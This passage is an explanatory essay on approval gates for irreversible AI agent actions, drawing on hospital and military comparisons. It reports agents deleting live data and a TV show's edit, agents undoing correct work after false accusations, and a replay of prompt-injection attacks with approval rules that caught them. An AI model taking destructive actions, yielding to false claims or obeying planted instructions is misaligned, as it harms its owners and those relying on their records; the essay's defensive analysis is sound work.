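It is unclear how many AI actions are this easy to undo. An Anthropic study, as summarised by the software company Cosmic, found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, examined 536 tools that agents can use and labelled 115 of the 203 that change something (57%) as irreversible.

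One figure counts actions and the other counts tools, and agents may use the reversible tools far more often. The tool labels are also only drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI help, he agreed with 75 and rated another 67 as harder to undo than the draft did. Even the low figure of 0.8% means eight actions a day out of 1,000 proposals, more than the five that the hospital group's full chain handles.

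Undoing a mistake can also cause another one. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later change by someone else, and restored the original. The later change disappeared in all eight cases. Software that merged the versions kept the later change when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. In a hospital, restoring last night's backup could erase allergy records nurses entered this morning.

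Some harm remains even after lost data is perfectly restored. A doctor may have prescribed the wrong drug while a record was missing. And if an agent sends patient files to a stranger, restoring a backup doesn't undo the disclosure.

### One flaw in thousands of proposals

Thousands of copies of an agent can share the same flaw, whereas strike crews differ in training and experience, so we can learn only a little about one crew from another's mistake.

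Similar mistakes have recurred across products. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had confused a live system with a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In October, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) described an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

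The nine harmful proposals may arrive together. A faulty update could make the hospital's agent misread every login date and propose nine bad deletions in an afternoon. A reviewer who accepts the first will probably accept the rest, so the worst day could be much worse even if the average number of mistakes per year stays the same. When a reviewer finds a wrong fact, the gate should hold every other proposal that relies on the same kind of fact. A daily cap on deletions would limit the damage if nobody notices the error.

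The same repetition makes AI agents easier to study, because researchers can put one agent through the same situation many times. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) measured how often agents undid correct work after being falsely accused of making mistakes. A gate that held destructive actions until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut these reversals by about 72% across two models. A written instruction to find such evidence first cut them by about 69%, so instructions can help, despite what happened at Replit and PocketOS.

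### Enemies, deadlines and the law

The law of war permits some civilian deaths, but a hospital has no similar allowance for losing patients' records to save on storage. The hospital therefore has little reason to copy the military's cut-offs for expected casualties, and can refuse to delete anything while any patient's records are missing from the new system.

A hospital can also ask the people who would be affected. The records manager could have phoned a pacemaker patient, and the engineer could have phoned the researcher. Many of the checks that make an AI gate reliable are ordinary conversations like these. An officer planning a strike usually can't phone the building to ask who is inside, because a warning might let the enemy escape or set an ambush.

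But companies do face attackers and short deadlines. In November 2026, several large US banks and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency suffered outages. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to botched repairs of security flaws. AI tools were finding flaws faster than staff could test the repairs. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 employees keep up.

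Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a repair "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". A form listing those systems would have helped, as would installing each repair on a few machines first. Waiting 13 months would not have helped, because an attacker could use the flaw in the meantime. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse.

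Attackers can also try to turn an agent against its owner. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs in which attackers had planted instructions for an agent, and they could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. A simple rule that required approval mainly for actions that would change something covered 18 of them. A stricter rule covered all 29 by also requiring approval when an agent that had read data tried to contact an outside address not on an approved list. The stricter rule added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

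All the runs used one old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The extra 11 attacks count only if fetching a web page is treated as a way to leak data. The replay also stops at the request for approval, so it can't show whether a reviewer would have recognised the attack and refused.
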